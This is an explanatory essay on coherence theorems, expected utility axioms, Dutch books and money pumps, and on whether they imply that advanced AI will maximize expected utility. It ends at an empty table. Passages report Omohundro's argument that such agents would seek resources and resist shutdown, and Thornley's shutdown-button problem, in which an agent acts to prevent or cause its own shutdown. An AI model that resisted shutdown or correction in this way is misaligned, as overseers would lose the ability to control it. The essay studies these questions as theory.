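# Coherence theorems and money-pump arguments: what formal proof can settle about rational agents

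## What is the argument that coherent agents must maximize expected utility?

Expected utility theory is the standard theory, in economics and much of philosophy, of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. In outline, an agent (anything that has preferences and acts on them, such as a person, firm or machine) gives each possible outcome a number, multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its best-known axioms in 1944. People often fail to choose this way, and behavioural economics developed largely to study these failures.

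Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent whose preferences do not fit expected utility theory will, in some situation, give up things it values and get nothing for them. Since 2007 some writers on AI safety have predicted on this basis that very capable machines will avoid such losses and will therefore behave as expected utility maximizers. Whether any theorem supports this prediction is in dispute.

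### Preferences, lotteries and utility

Expected utility theory is about rankings of lotteries. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a philosopher's defence of the theory, defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A lottery, which Gustafsson calls a prospect, is a probability distribution over final outcomes. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one possible outcome.

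X ≽ Y means that the agent finds X at least as preferable as Y. This relation is called weak preference, or just preference, and the others are defined in terms of it. Strict preference, X ≻ Y, means that X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. Indifference, X ~ Y, means that both hold. The definitions also allow neither to hold, which is called a preferential gap. Much of the dispute is about whether a capable agent could have such a gap.

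Utilities are harder to determine than rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to explain them. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order represent that ranking, but the order alone is not enough to compare gambles. For example, an even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average of an even gamble between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. If the 5 is changed to a 10, the outcomes are still ranked the same way, but the second gamble now has the higher average.

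So the traveller has to answer a further question: what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the consolation prize, would be exactly as good as Bangkok for certain? Say the answer is 3/4. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. Then

u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

The sum on the right is the expected utility of the gamble. In general, for a lottery L that gives each outcome o with probability p(o), EU(L) = Σ p(o) · u(o). An even gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam has expected utility 1/2, so a traveller who maximizes expected utility chooses Bangkok instead. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so utilities of 1, 4 and 5 for the three cities would produce the same choices.

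### The four axioms

That calculation took for granted that the traveller judges gambles by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's achievement was to replace this assumption with conditions on the preferences themselves. Let pX + (1−p)Z stand for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. For all lotteries X, Y and Z:

1. Completeness: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
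2. Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
3. Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, does not disturb a preference.
4. Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. A good enough chance of the best beats the middle option for certain, and a poor enough chance loses to it.

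The theorem is that preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u exists such that X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). An agent with such preferences is an expected utility maximizer, even if it calculates nothing and has no utilities stored inside it.

All of the axioms can be questioned. On completeness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The answer depends on what a preference is. If it is only a disposition to choose, completeness is almost guaranteed, because the agent will end up choosing something. But most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, and an agent may not have made a judgement about every pair of options. Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would accept no risk of death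 for ten dollars, though the same people would take the small risk of crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

The exact wording of the axioms also matters. The encyclopedia's version of independence has ≽ where the version above has ≻. Its continuity axiom requires only that some mixture of the best and the worst, possibly with probability 0 or 1, is exactly as good as the middle option. Suppose a traveller choosing among lotteries over Cardiff and Amsterdam cares only whether there is any chance of Cardiff. A 1 per cent chance of Cardiff is then as good as certainty, and both are better than Amsterdam for sure. This traveller satisfies all four axioms in the encyclopedia's wording, but no utility function fits these preferences. Cardiff would need a higher utility than Amsterdam, so a 70 per cent chance of Cardiff would have to be better than a 30 per cent chance, and the traveller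 is indifferent between those. The strict form of independence excludes this case. Since Cardiff is better than Amsterdam, it requires Cardiff for certain to be better than an even chance of each, and the traveller is indifferent between those too.

### From axioms to a prediction about machines

A strategy is dominated if it leaves the agent worse off than another available one in some respect it cares about, and better off in none. With that term the coherence argument is short:

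1. Certain theorems state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as an expected utility maximizer.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as expected utility maximizers.

Premise 1 is presented as mathematics, and premise 2 is a forecast about engineering. Gustafsson asks a somewhat different question, which is whether rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms. Even if it does, that alone would not predict how any person or machine will behave, because a person can be irrational for a lifetime.

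The argument seems to have entered the discussion of AI with Steve Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), which argues that systems able to inspect and rewrite themselves are driven towards the kind of agent von Neumann described, whatever design they start from. Omohundro gave the reasoning in a talk that September, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). The older approach started from axioms, and he questioned why a system that came about in some complicated way should obey them. He thought it would be much stronger to show that a system loses something by violating them. So he recast the theory in terms of "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up resources (space, time, matter or free energy) with no benefit by the agent's own standards.

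Omohundro's worked example is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It keeps driving around this loop, paying for petrol each time. He then mentioned two further cases, choice with known probabilities, as at a roulette wheel, and choice with partial information, as at a horse race. In these cases, the vulnerabilities are sets of bets that lose money whatever the outcome. He called them much more important than the loop, but omitted the details and stated only the result that an agent with none of the vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, which has a utility function and subjective probabilities and maximizes expected utility.

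Omohundro supported premise 2 with an argument from self-modification. He described a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this flaw because the bird's ancestors had not encountered bumpers. Omohundro argued that a self-improving system can look ahead to situations it has never met, find the ones in which it would lose out, and repair itself. This is plausible, but it assumes that the system can see its own preferences clearly, can change them, and regards the change as an improvement.

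Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is the fullest popular statement of the argument. It also opens with a loop, this time of pizza toppings. A customer pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom at no charge, and ends up with the original slice and one penny less. Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, presents this as one instance of "a large family of coherence theorems" that all point to the same structure.

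After discussing loops, the essay gives two examples about prices. A hospital administrator called Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can buy a liver transplant that costs $1 million and saves one life, or a dialysis machine that costs $100,000 and saves three. If he buys the transplant and not the machine, he could have saved two more lives and kept $900,000. If he avoids every mistake of this kind, then, apart from complications with very large purchases, his spending will look as if he had put a single dollar price on a life, even if he finds the idea repugnant and has never thought of a figure. In the second example, a trader called Alice swaps 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. No consistent exchange rate between the fruits can explain these trades, which take her from 8 apples and an orange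 to 5 apples and an orange.

These examples show that wasteful choices and inconsistent prices go together, but they show less about where the preferences come from. Robert's aim of saving as many lives as possible already ranks every result against every other, so the example assumes completeness. Yudkowsky is more open about the gap than some who cite him. He says the real argument for the step to expected utility proper is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, a result from statistics that he admits he cannot reduce to a simple demonstration. In a footnote, he adds that nothing in the essay is really a coherence theorem and describes its contents as intuitive arguments that such a theorem ought to exist.

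In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley denied premise 1. He argued that none of the theorems people cite for it states that agents who can't be represented as expected utility maximizers are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments are meant to show this, but in Thornley's view their conclusions are not theorems, because the arguments depend on substantive assumptions about how agents choose.

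AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, makes a milder criticism of premise 2. It accepts the link between incoherence and loss, but infers only a pressure towards coherence. For that pressure to change an agent from within, the agent must be able to detect the flaw, stand to lose enough from it to make fixing it worthwhile, respond to the loss by wanting to be coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. The page leaves open how strong the pressure is, and allows that it may often be too weak to matter.

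### What hangs on the answer

The argument became prominent because of what its proponents expect maximizers to do. Omohundro derived from the model four "drives" towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources, and creativity. If an agent can reach almost any goal more easily with more resources, and almost no goal once it is switched off, then even a program built only to play chess has a reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off. He allowed that an explicit opposing goal could override a drive, though the agent would be somewhat worse off.

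It is doubtful how much of this follows from coherence alone. AI Impacts repeats the AI researcher Rohin Shah's point that, whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history of behaviour above all others, so even an agent that lies on the ground and twitches can be a perfect expected utility maximizer. Grace nevertheless thinks that agents that start with ordinary goals will usually become more goal-directed as they become more coherent, because they stop working against themselves. That may well be right, but it relies on a view about which goals AI systems are likely to start with, and that view doesn't follow from the axioms.

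A proposal for making AI systems safe gives a second reason to care. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes Thornley's version of the problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved, from six assumptions about the agent, that if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, it will reliably act to prevent the pressing. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button itself.

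The safe course is therefore an agent with no preference about whether the button is pressed, but this fails if its preferences are complete, because having no strict preference then means being indifferent. Let U₁ and U₂ be any two lotteries the agent might get with the button unpressed, and P one it might get with the button pressed. If U₁ ~ P and P ~ U₂, then by transitivity U₁ ~ U₂. The agent is therefore useless, because it is indifferent between doing its job well and doing it badly. An agent with a preferential gap avoids this problem, because it can prefer U₁ to U₂ and still rank neither of them against P. This is why there is interest in building agents with incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) even treats them as a condition of safety.

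If both premises of the coherence argument are true, that hope is misplaced, since a sufficiently advanced agent would not keep its preference gaps. If premise 1 fails for completeness, the design remains possible, but it may not be worth adopting. Thorstad argues that the technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that the argument for needing them relies on assumptions nobody has yet adequately supported. For instance, one of Thornley's six assumptions is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

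### What a proof assistant certifies

A computer could help settle a dispute over whether a theorem exists. The user of a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, writes the definitions, hypotheses and conclusion in a formal language and supplies a proof, which the program accepts only if every step follows by the rules of logic. Acceptance shows that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses as written, but not that the hypotheses are true of any person or machine, or that a formal definition of "preference" captures what anyone meant by the word. For example, a checked proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would not show whether any AI system has complete preferences. A sound proof assistant would reject any proof of the theorem from the encyclopedia's axioms, because the traveller who wants only some chance of Cardiff is a counter-model, an explicit case in which the hypotheses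 hold and the conclusion fails. A proof assistant could also test Premise 1 of the coherence argument once someone has defined "liable to pursue dominated strategies", but not Premise 2, which is a claim about what engineers will build.

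## What do the theorems cited for it prove?

Thornley rejected premise 1 after surveying the theorems that writers on AI had cited for it. The main ones are the von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey and Cox theorems, the Dutch book theorem, and the complete class theorem. Whether he is right depends on each theorem's assumptions and conclusion.

### Von Neumann and Morgenstern

This theorem takes the probabilities as given and links the four axioms to the existence of a utility function. One direction is easy to prove. An expected utility maximizer's preferences are complete and transitive because the real numbers are ordered, and they satisfy independence and continuity because of the arithmetic of averages.

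The harder direction of the proof constructs a utility function from the axioms. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and let M(p) be the lottery that gives the best outcome B with probability p and the worst outcome W otherwise.

1. *Best and worst.* Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order, so B and W exist. Independence then places every lottery somewhere between them. If B ~ W, the agent is indifferent between all lotteries and a constant utility function will do, so suppose B ≻ W.
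2. *More chance of B is better.* If p > q, then M(q) is M(p) with some of its probability moved to W, and by independence M(p) ≻ M(q).
3. *The indifference probability.* Take any lottery L and raise p from 0 to 1. M(p) keeps improving, so there is a single value p* at which it stops being worse than L. By continuity, M(p*) cannot itself be worse than L, since adding a tiny chance of B would leave it worse and the switch would come later. For a similar reason it cannot be better. By completeness, the only possibility left is M(p*) ~ L. Let u(L) = p*.
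4. *Linearity.* Consider a lottery that gives L with probability q and L′ otherwise. Independence allows M(u(L)) to replace L and M(u(L′)) to replace L′. Only B and W are now left, and the total chance of B is q·u(L) + (1−q)·u(L′). That number is therefore the utility of the mixture. Applying this repeatedly gives u(L) = Σ p(o) · u(o).
5. *Ranking.* By step 2 and transitivity, L ≽ L′ exactly when u(L) ≥ u(L′).

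For the traveller who finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, step 4 means that an even gamble between Bangkok and Amsterdam is as good as a 3/8 chance of Cardiff.

Step 4 has a small gap. It swaps lotteries between which the agent is indifferent, but the strict form of independence covers only strict preference. Continuity helps justify the swap. Suppose X ~ Y, both are better than Z, and yet pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z. By continuity, the first mixture would still be better if X were replaced by X′, a lottery that gives X with high probability and Z otherwise. But X′ is worse than X, and so worse than Y, so independence makes pX′ + (1−p)Z worse than pY + (1−p)Z, which is a contradiction. The other cases are similar.

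Completeness matters most in step 3. Without it, M(p) could be neither better than L, nor worse, nor exactly as good for a whole range of values of p, and L would then have no single utility. The theorem does not imply that an agent with incomplete preferences loses anything, because it involves no trades, sequences of choices or dominated strategies.

### Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with probabilities and derived utilities. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had gone the other way, using money as the measure of utility and deriving probabilities from bets. Leonard Savage derived both at once in 1954. His agent ranks acts, where an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world and no probabilities are given. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, list his axioms for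 acts with finitely many different consequences:

- P1: the ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
- P2: if two acts have the same consequences in some event, what those consequences are makes no difference to how the acts compare.
- P3: in any event that matters to the agent at all, replacing one consequence by a better one improves the act.
- P4: which of two events the agent would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize.
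- P5: the agent prefers some consequence to some other.
- P6: if f ≻ g, then for any consequence the states can be divided into finitely many pieces, so small that putting that consequence into f or g on any one piece leaves f better.

The theorem assumes P6 and a rich enough collection of events (a σ-algebra). Given these, P1 to P5 hold if and only if the ranking of acts matches expected utility for some utility function and some probability function that can divide every event in any proportion. The probabilities come from P4, under which an agent that would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow counts rain as more likely.

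In Thornley's summary, an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy Savage's axioms. The "only if" is too strong, because a maximizer can violate P6. Suppose the only states are the six faces of a fair die, and the agent prefers a prize on a six to nothing. However the faces are divided, some piece contains the six, and removing the prize on that piece leaves nothing, so P6 fails even if the agent maximizes expected utility. Abdellaoui and Wakker note that P6 rules out finite sets of states in general. They prove a version of the theorem with weaker conditions that covers the die, though one of those conditions is still stronger than maximizing requires. Thornley also describes Savage's agent as ranking lotteries, but it ranks acts, which is why the theorem can derive probabilities instead of assuming them.

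Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey's theorem replaces acts with propositions, which the agent ranks by how welcome their truth would be. It assumes a complete, atomless algebra of propositions, meaning roughly that even infinitely many propositions can be joined by "and" or "or", and that every possible proposition divides into more specific ones. The agent's ranking covers all of them except the contradiction, and it must be complete, transitive and continuous. It must also satisfy two further conditions:

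- Averaging: if A and B cannot both be true and A ≻ B, then "A or B" lies strictly between them. If A ~ B, then "A or B" is as good as either.
- Impartiality: suppose A and B are equally welcome and cannot both be true. Take a third proposition C that is incompatible with both and not equally welcome. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C" for one such C, the same is true for every such C.

Impartiality is there to detect equal probabilities, since C pulls A and B by the same amount only if they are equally likely. The conclusion is that a probability function P and a value function V exist such that A ≽ B exactly when V(A) ≥ V(B), and for incompatible A and B

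V(A or B) = [P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Unlike in Savage's theorem, the same preference ranking often fits several different probability functions P. But both theorems, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, assume completeness, and neither involves loss.

### Cox's theorem

Richard Cox's theorem of 1946 is about degrees of belief alone. Its main assumptions are that:

- the plausibility of a proposition, given some background information, is a real number;
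- the plausibility of "B and C" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of C given B;
- the plausibility of "not B" depends only on that of B;
- these dependences are suitably regular, so that, for instance, "not B" becomes less plausible as B becomes more so.

Cox's theorem shows that plausibilities meeting its conditions can be rescaled into probabilities. The proof uses the fact that "A and (B and C)" is the same claim as "(A and B) and C", so the rule for combining plausibilities must give the same answer either way. Under strong enough regularity conditions, only multiplication, possibly on a different scale, does this. For example, an agent that reports the square of each probability would give a fair coin 0.25 for heads and 0.25 for tails. It still satisfies Cox's conditions, because taking square roots recovers the probabilities.

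The informal assumptions listed above are not quite enough to prove Cox's theorem. Joseph Halpern published a finite counter-model in 1999, and the theorem also needs the agent to have plausibilities for a wide enough range of propositions. *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* mentions this requirement, which the existence of a fair coin is enough to meet. It also describes the use of real numbers as a very large assumption in itself. Real numbers can always be compared, so this assumption excludes any agent that cannot rank two claims by plausibility. Cox's theorem does not mention preferences.

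### The Dutch book theorem

A Dutch book is a set of bets on which one side loses money however things turn out. Suppose an agent has credence (degree of belief) 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not, and it buys and sells $1 tickets at prices equal to its credences. It pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it does not. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent has paid $1.20 to collect $1 and is certain to lose 20 cents. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy the two tickets from the agent for 80 cents and collect $1.

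The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general result in terms of betting quotients, which are prices per dollar of stake. If an agent's quotients violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss to one side. The axioms are that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, that anything certain has probability 1, and that the probability that one or the other of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. The converse theorem is that if the quotients obey the axioms, no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss. The encyclopedia credits the converse to John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman in 1955, whereas Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, attributes both directions to de Finetti's work of 1931.

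*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) explains a geometric proof, also due to de Finetti. The proof represents each possible world as a list of ones and zeros showing which claims are true. For "rain" and "no rain", the two worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The credences that obey the probability axioms are exactly the weighted averages of the worlds, which here form the line segment between the two points. The credences (0.6, 0.6) lie off the segment, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). The difference, (0.1, 0.1), gives the stakes for the losing bets. A stake of 10 cents on each claim costs 12 cents in total and returns 10 in either world. The method works in general because some flat surface separates a convex set of this kind from any point outside it, and the direction at right angles to that surface gives the stakes. *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) extends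 the correspondence to bets on any quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature.

Conversely, if the credences are a weighted average of the worlds, the price of any set of bets is the same weighted average of its payoffs. An average cannot be higher than every number that goes into it, so in at least one world the agent gets back what it paid or more.

The no-arbitrage theorem of finance has the same structure. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) treats the two as a single theorem about either beliefs or prices. In a market with finitely many possible states, an arbitrage is a portfolio that costs nothing, never loses money and makes money in at least one state. No arbitrage exists if and only if every state can be given a positive probability so that each asset's price equals its expected payoff, ignoring interest.

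As Maggis notes, this condition is stronger than de Finetti's. Suppose an agent is certain that it will rain, although it might not, and pays $1 for the rain ticket. The agent obeys the probability axioms and faces no sure loss, but it can at best break even, so keeping the dollar dominates buying the ticket. The probability axioms therefore do not rule out dominated strategies in the sense premise 1 needs. To rule them out, the agent must also give every possible state positive probability. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* words its converse as if it excluded these bets too, which is true only with this added requirement.

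With infinitely many states, coherence in de Finetti's sense is weaker still. In one of Maggis's examples, the state is a number greater than 0 and no greater than 1, and an asset pays that number. An agent that prices the asset at zero is coherent, because no fixed minimum loss is guaranteed, yet it loses money in every state if it sells the asset.

The theorem also assumes that the agent names one price for each ticket and will either buy or sell at that price. This assumption corresponds to completeness. Suppose an agent would buy either weather ticket at 40 cents, sell either at 60 cents, and do neither in between. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets receives 80 cents and pays out $1, and one who buys both pays $1.20 and gets back $1. No Dutch book is possible, though the agent has no single credence in rain. Maggis quotes a version of the finance theorem from Robert Nau that allows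 such gaps. It requires only that each expected value lie between the buying and selling prices.

Dutch book arguments also assume that an agent's price for two bets together is the sum of its prices for each. Without this assumption, an agent could value each weather ticket at 60 cents and still refuse to pay more than $1 for the pair. The assumption is natural for an agent that already maximizes expected money, and *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* objects that Dutch book arguments seem to assume expected utility in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an agent can refuse to bet, and that a bookmaker could just as well take the other side of the bets and guarantee the agent a profit.

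Thornley's survey also covers the Dutch book argument for conditionalization, the rule that on learning E an agent should adopt its old credences given E. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 today that it will rain, and plans to have credence 0.6 tomorrow whatever the forecast. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from it today for 50 cents that pays $1 if it rains, then sell the ticket back tomorrow for 60 cents. Thornley states that an agent is open to a sure loss if and only if it updates by a rule other than conditionalization. But Dmitri Gallow points out in a 2019 paper listed on PhilArchive that the theorems depend on assumptions about what evidence the agent might receive. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* extends the result to evidence that had probability 0 beforehand, again only for specified kinds of learning.

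For finitely many events, a computer can find the worst Dutch book quickly. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using this to test language models. The tester asks a model for probabilities of related events, then calculates the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. For the credences 0.6 and 0.6, it is ten cents. A model passes if its answers fit some probability function, even a very bad one.

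### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky relied on Wald's complete class theorem. In its setting, an agent makes an observation and acts on it without knowing which of several states it is in. A policy assigns an action, possibly a random one, to each observation, and has an average payoff in each state. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) explains that a class of policies is complete if every policy outside it is dominated by one inside it. Wald proved that, under certain conditions, the policies that maximize expected payoff for some probabilities of the states form a complete class.

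In a simple case with nothing to observe, a street vendor can stock ice cream, umbrellas or newspapers. Ice cream yields a utility of 1 in sun and 0 in rain, umbrellas yield 0 in sun and 1 in rain, and newspapers yield 0.4 in either. Neither alternative dominates newspapers, which do better than ice cream in rain and better than umbrellas in sun. But no weighting of sun and rain gives newspapers the highest average utility. If sun has weight p and rain has weight 1−p, ice cream scores p and umbrellas score 1−p. The larger of these is always at least 0.5, while newspapers score 0.4.

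So the theorem's conclusion is false with only three options, but it becomes true once the vendor can choose at random. Tossing a coin between ice cream and umbrellas gives (0.5, 0.5) on average, which dominates newspapers. The undominated policies now have average payoffs on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and all of them maximize the equally weighted average of the sun and rain payoffs.

The general proof again uses separation. Allowing random choice makes the set of available payoffs convex. If a policy is undominated, this set does not overlap with the set of payoffs that would improve on that policy's, so a flat surface separates the two. The components of the vector perpendicular to that surface, scaled to add up to 1, are the probabilities. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) describes this for finitely many states and notes that in more general settings an undominated policy may be only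 a limit of policies that maximize expected payoff. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) proves a version for infinitely many states, provided that the set of states is compact, each policy's average loss varies continuously with the state, and the set of achievable losses includes its lower boundary.

Thornley states that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that are positive in every state. This is correct if there are finitely many states and the available policies are all the random mixtures of a finite list, a case Duanmu and colleagues state explicitly. It can fail otherwise, even with two states. Suppose the available payoffs are all pairs (x, y) with x and y at least 0 and x² + y² at most 1, which form a quarter of a disc. Nothing dominates (1, 0), because no other policy gets 1 in the first state. But if the second state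 has any positive probability, a point slightly further round the curve has a higher expected payoff, so (1, 0) is the best choice only if that probability is exactly 0. Duanmu and colleagues restore the link by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

The coin toss gives the vendor a payoff of 0.5 in sun only if an even chance of 1 and 0 is worth 0.5 to the vendor, which means that the vendor already values gambles with known probabilities by their expected utility. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes completeness and transitivity. It assumes more than that, namely a utility function and the expected utility rule for known probabilities, and derives only the probabilities of the states.

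Those probabilities need not be the agent's own, either. A vendor who is 99 per cent sure of sun but stocks umbrellas anyway is not following a dominated strategy, because no other choice does as well in rain. If the list of states is long enough to include, for every policy, a state in which it alone does best, no policy is dominated and the theorem rules out none of them.

### How far Thornley's survey is right

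| Theorem | Is loss or dominance part of it? | What does it constrain? | Does it assume completeness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | No | Preferences between lotteries | Yes, as an axiom |
| Savage | No | Preferences between acts, and through them beliefs | Yes, in P1 |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | No | Preferences between propositions, and through them beliefs | Yes, as an axiom |
| Cox | No | Beliefs | Not of preferences, but every plausibility is a real number |
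| Dutch book and converse | Yes, sure loss | Beliefs, as betting prices | In effect, since each bet has a single price |
| Complete class | Yes, dominance | Choice of policy | Yes, since every result has a utility |

Thornley's main conclusion is correct. No theorem in the table derives all of expected utility theory from the avoidance of dominated strategies. The two that involve loss assume an agent that already puts a number on everything it might gain, so neither can show that an agent with preferential gaps is at risk. But he overstates one point when he says that Dutch book arguments place no constraints on preferences. An agent that will pay 60 cents for a ticket prefers the ticket to 59 cents, so a constraint on its prices also constrains its preferences between bets and money, though this falls far short of the four axioms.

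Afriat's theorem, which is not on this list but which Andrews also discusses, comes closer in one respect, because it helps connect exploitation with having no utility function. It concerns a shopper who buys bundles of goods at various prices. The purchases fit some utility function if and only if they satisfy a consistency condition, which forbids certain loops in the preferences they reveal. There are indices of how much money an adversary could in principle extract from the shopper that are positive exactly when the condition fails. But the utility is over bundles of goods, with no lotteries involved, and the data are purchases. A shopper with preferential gaps whose purchases happen to be consistent would still satisfy the condition.

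Thornley also examined Omohundro's attempt to derive the axioms from the absence of vulnerabilities, and found that it ignores completeness. It treats an agent without preference cycles as if it ranked everything in a single order, but an agent with no preferences at all has no cycles and ranks nothing. For choice under known probabilities, Omohundro relies on a simplified version of a 1987 argument by Jerry Green, which according to Thornley assumes every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence. Defending premise 1 therefore requires showing that violating the axioms themselves leads to loss. The arguments for that are money pumps, whether or not they should be called "coherence theorems".

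## Can an agent with cyclic preferences be exploited if it plans ahead?

The best-known money pump works against cyclic preferences, such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Gustafsson's example in *Money-Pump Arguments* is a coffee drinker choosing among cups A, B and C, which contain one, two and three lumps of sugar. The drinker cannot taste one extra lump and prefers less sugar when the taste is the same, so A ≻ B and B ≻ C. But the drinker can taste two extra lumps and likes sweeter coffee, so C ≻ A.

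Cycles can also come from reasonable-looking ways of weighing several considerations. *Money Pump with Foresight*, by Rabinowicz, describes an agent that compares options on a hundred criteria and prefers whichever does better on most of them. Such an agent can have a cycle of a hundred options in which each option beats the one before it, and the first beats the last, on ninety-nine criteria.

### The standard pump

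The agent starts with A. An exploiter offers it C in exchange for A, then B for C, then A⁻ for B, and goes away as soon as the agent refuses. A⁻ is a souring of A, in this case A minus a payment small enough that the agent still prefers A⁻ to B. What the agent ends up with depends on how it chooses over time:

- A myopic agent treats each offer as if it were the only choice it would ever make.
- A naive agent looks at everything it could still end up with, decides which of these results are acceptable, and starts on a plan that leads to one of them. It does not ask whether it will stick to the plan.
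- A sophisticated agent uses backward induction. It predicts what it would choose later and takes that into account now.

The myopic agent accepts all three trades and ends up with A⁻, when it could have kept A for free.

The naive agent needs a rule for choosing among A, A⁻, B and C, since each is worse than one of the others. Gustafsson's rule excludes an option only if another option beats both it and everything it beats. This excludes A⁻, because A beats both A⁻ and B, the only option that A⁻ beats. The naive agent may therefore set out to get B. But once it holds B, it can no longer get A, so it accepts A⁻ after all.

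The sophisticated agent starts from the end:

1. Holding B, it would accept A⁻.
2. Holding C, it would therefore be choosing between A⁻ and C. It prefers C to A, and so presumably to A⁻, and would refuse to trade.
3. Holding A, it is therefore choosing between C and A, and it accepts C.

It makes one trade, gets something it prefers to A, and pays nothing.

This escape matters because a money pump has to work on an agent that knows the whole sequence of offers. Anyone can lose to an exploiter who knows more than they do, however sensible their preferences. By the 1990s many philosophers thought that foresight protected agents from money pumps, and Rabinowicz had argued this himself. But in 1997 he found that a persistent exploiter can still succeed. In a simplified version of his pump, the exploiter makes three offers whatever the agent does, and repeats any offer the agent refuses.

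The agent will accept the last offer in any case, because it is always for something it prefers to what it has. If it accepts C at the start, accepting the next offer would lead to A⁻ and refusing it would lead to B, so it would accept and end up with A⁻. If it refuses C, accepting the next offer would lead to B and refusing it would lead to C, so it would accept and end up with B. Its first choice is therefore between A⁻ and B. It prefers A⁻, so it accepts C and ends up paying for A.

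The weakness of this pump is that the agent has to predict what it would do after an irrational step. Suppose it expects that, if it accepted C at the start, it would foolishly refuse every later offer and be left with C. It prefers B to C, so it refuses the first offer and gets B. A rational agent can expect this, because the foolish refusals would come only after a choice that was already irrational, and nothing obliges an agent to trust its own judgement after such a mistake.

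### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by reversing the order of the offers and letting an acceptance, not a refusal, end the tree. The agent again starts with A, and has up to three choices:

1. Take A⁻, or continue.
2. Take B, or continue.
3. Take C, or keep A.

At the last choice the agent would take C, which it prefers to A. The middle choice is therefore between B and C, and it would take B. The first choice is then between A⁻ and B, so it takes A⁻. It pays for A at the start, although refusing every offer would have left it with A without paying.

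Agents that plan less do better in this tree. The myopic agent refuses A⁻ and B, because it prefers A to both, and then takes C. The naive agent rules out A⁻ at the start and ends up with B or C. If it planned to keep A, it abandons that plan when it can take C.

| Way of choosing | Result in the standard pump | Result in the Upfront Money Pump |
|---|---|---|
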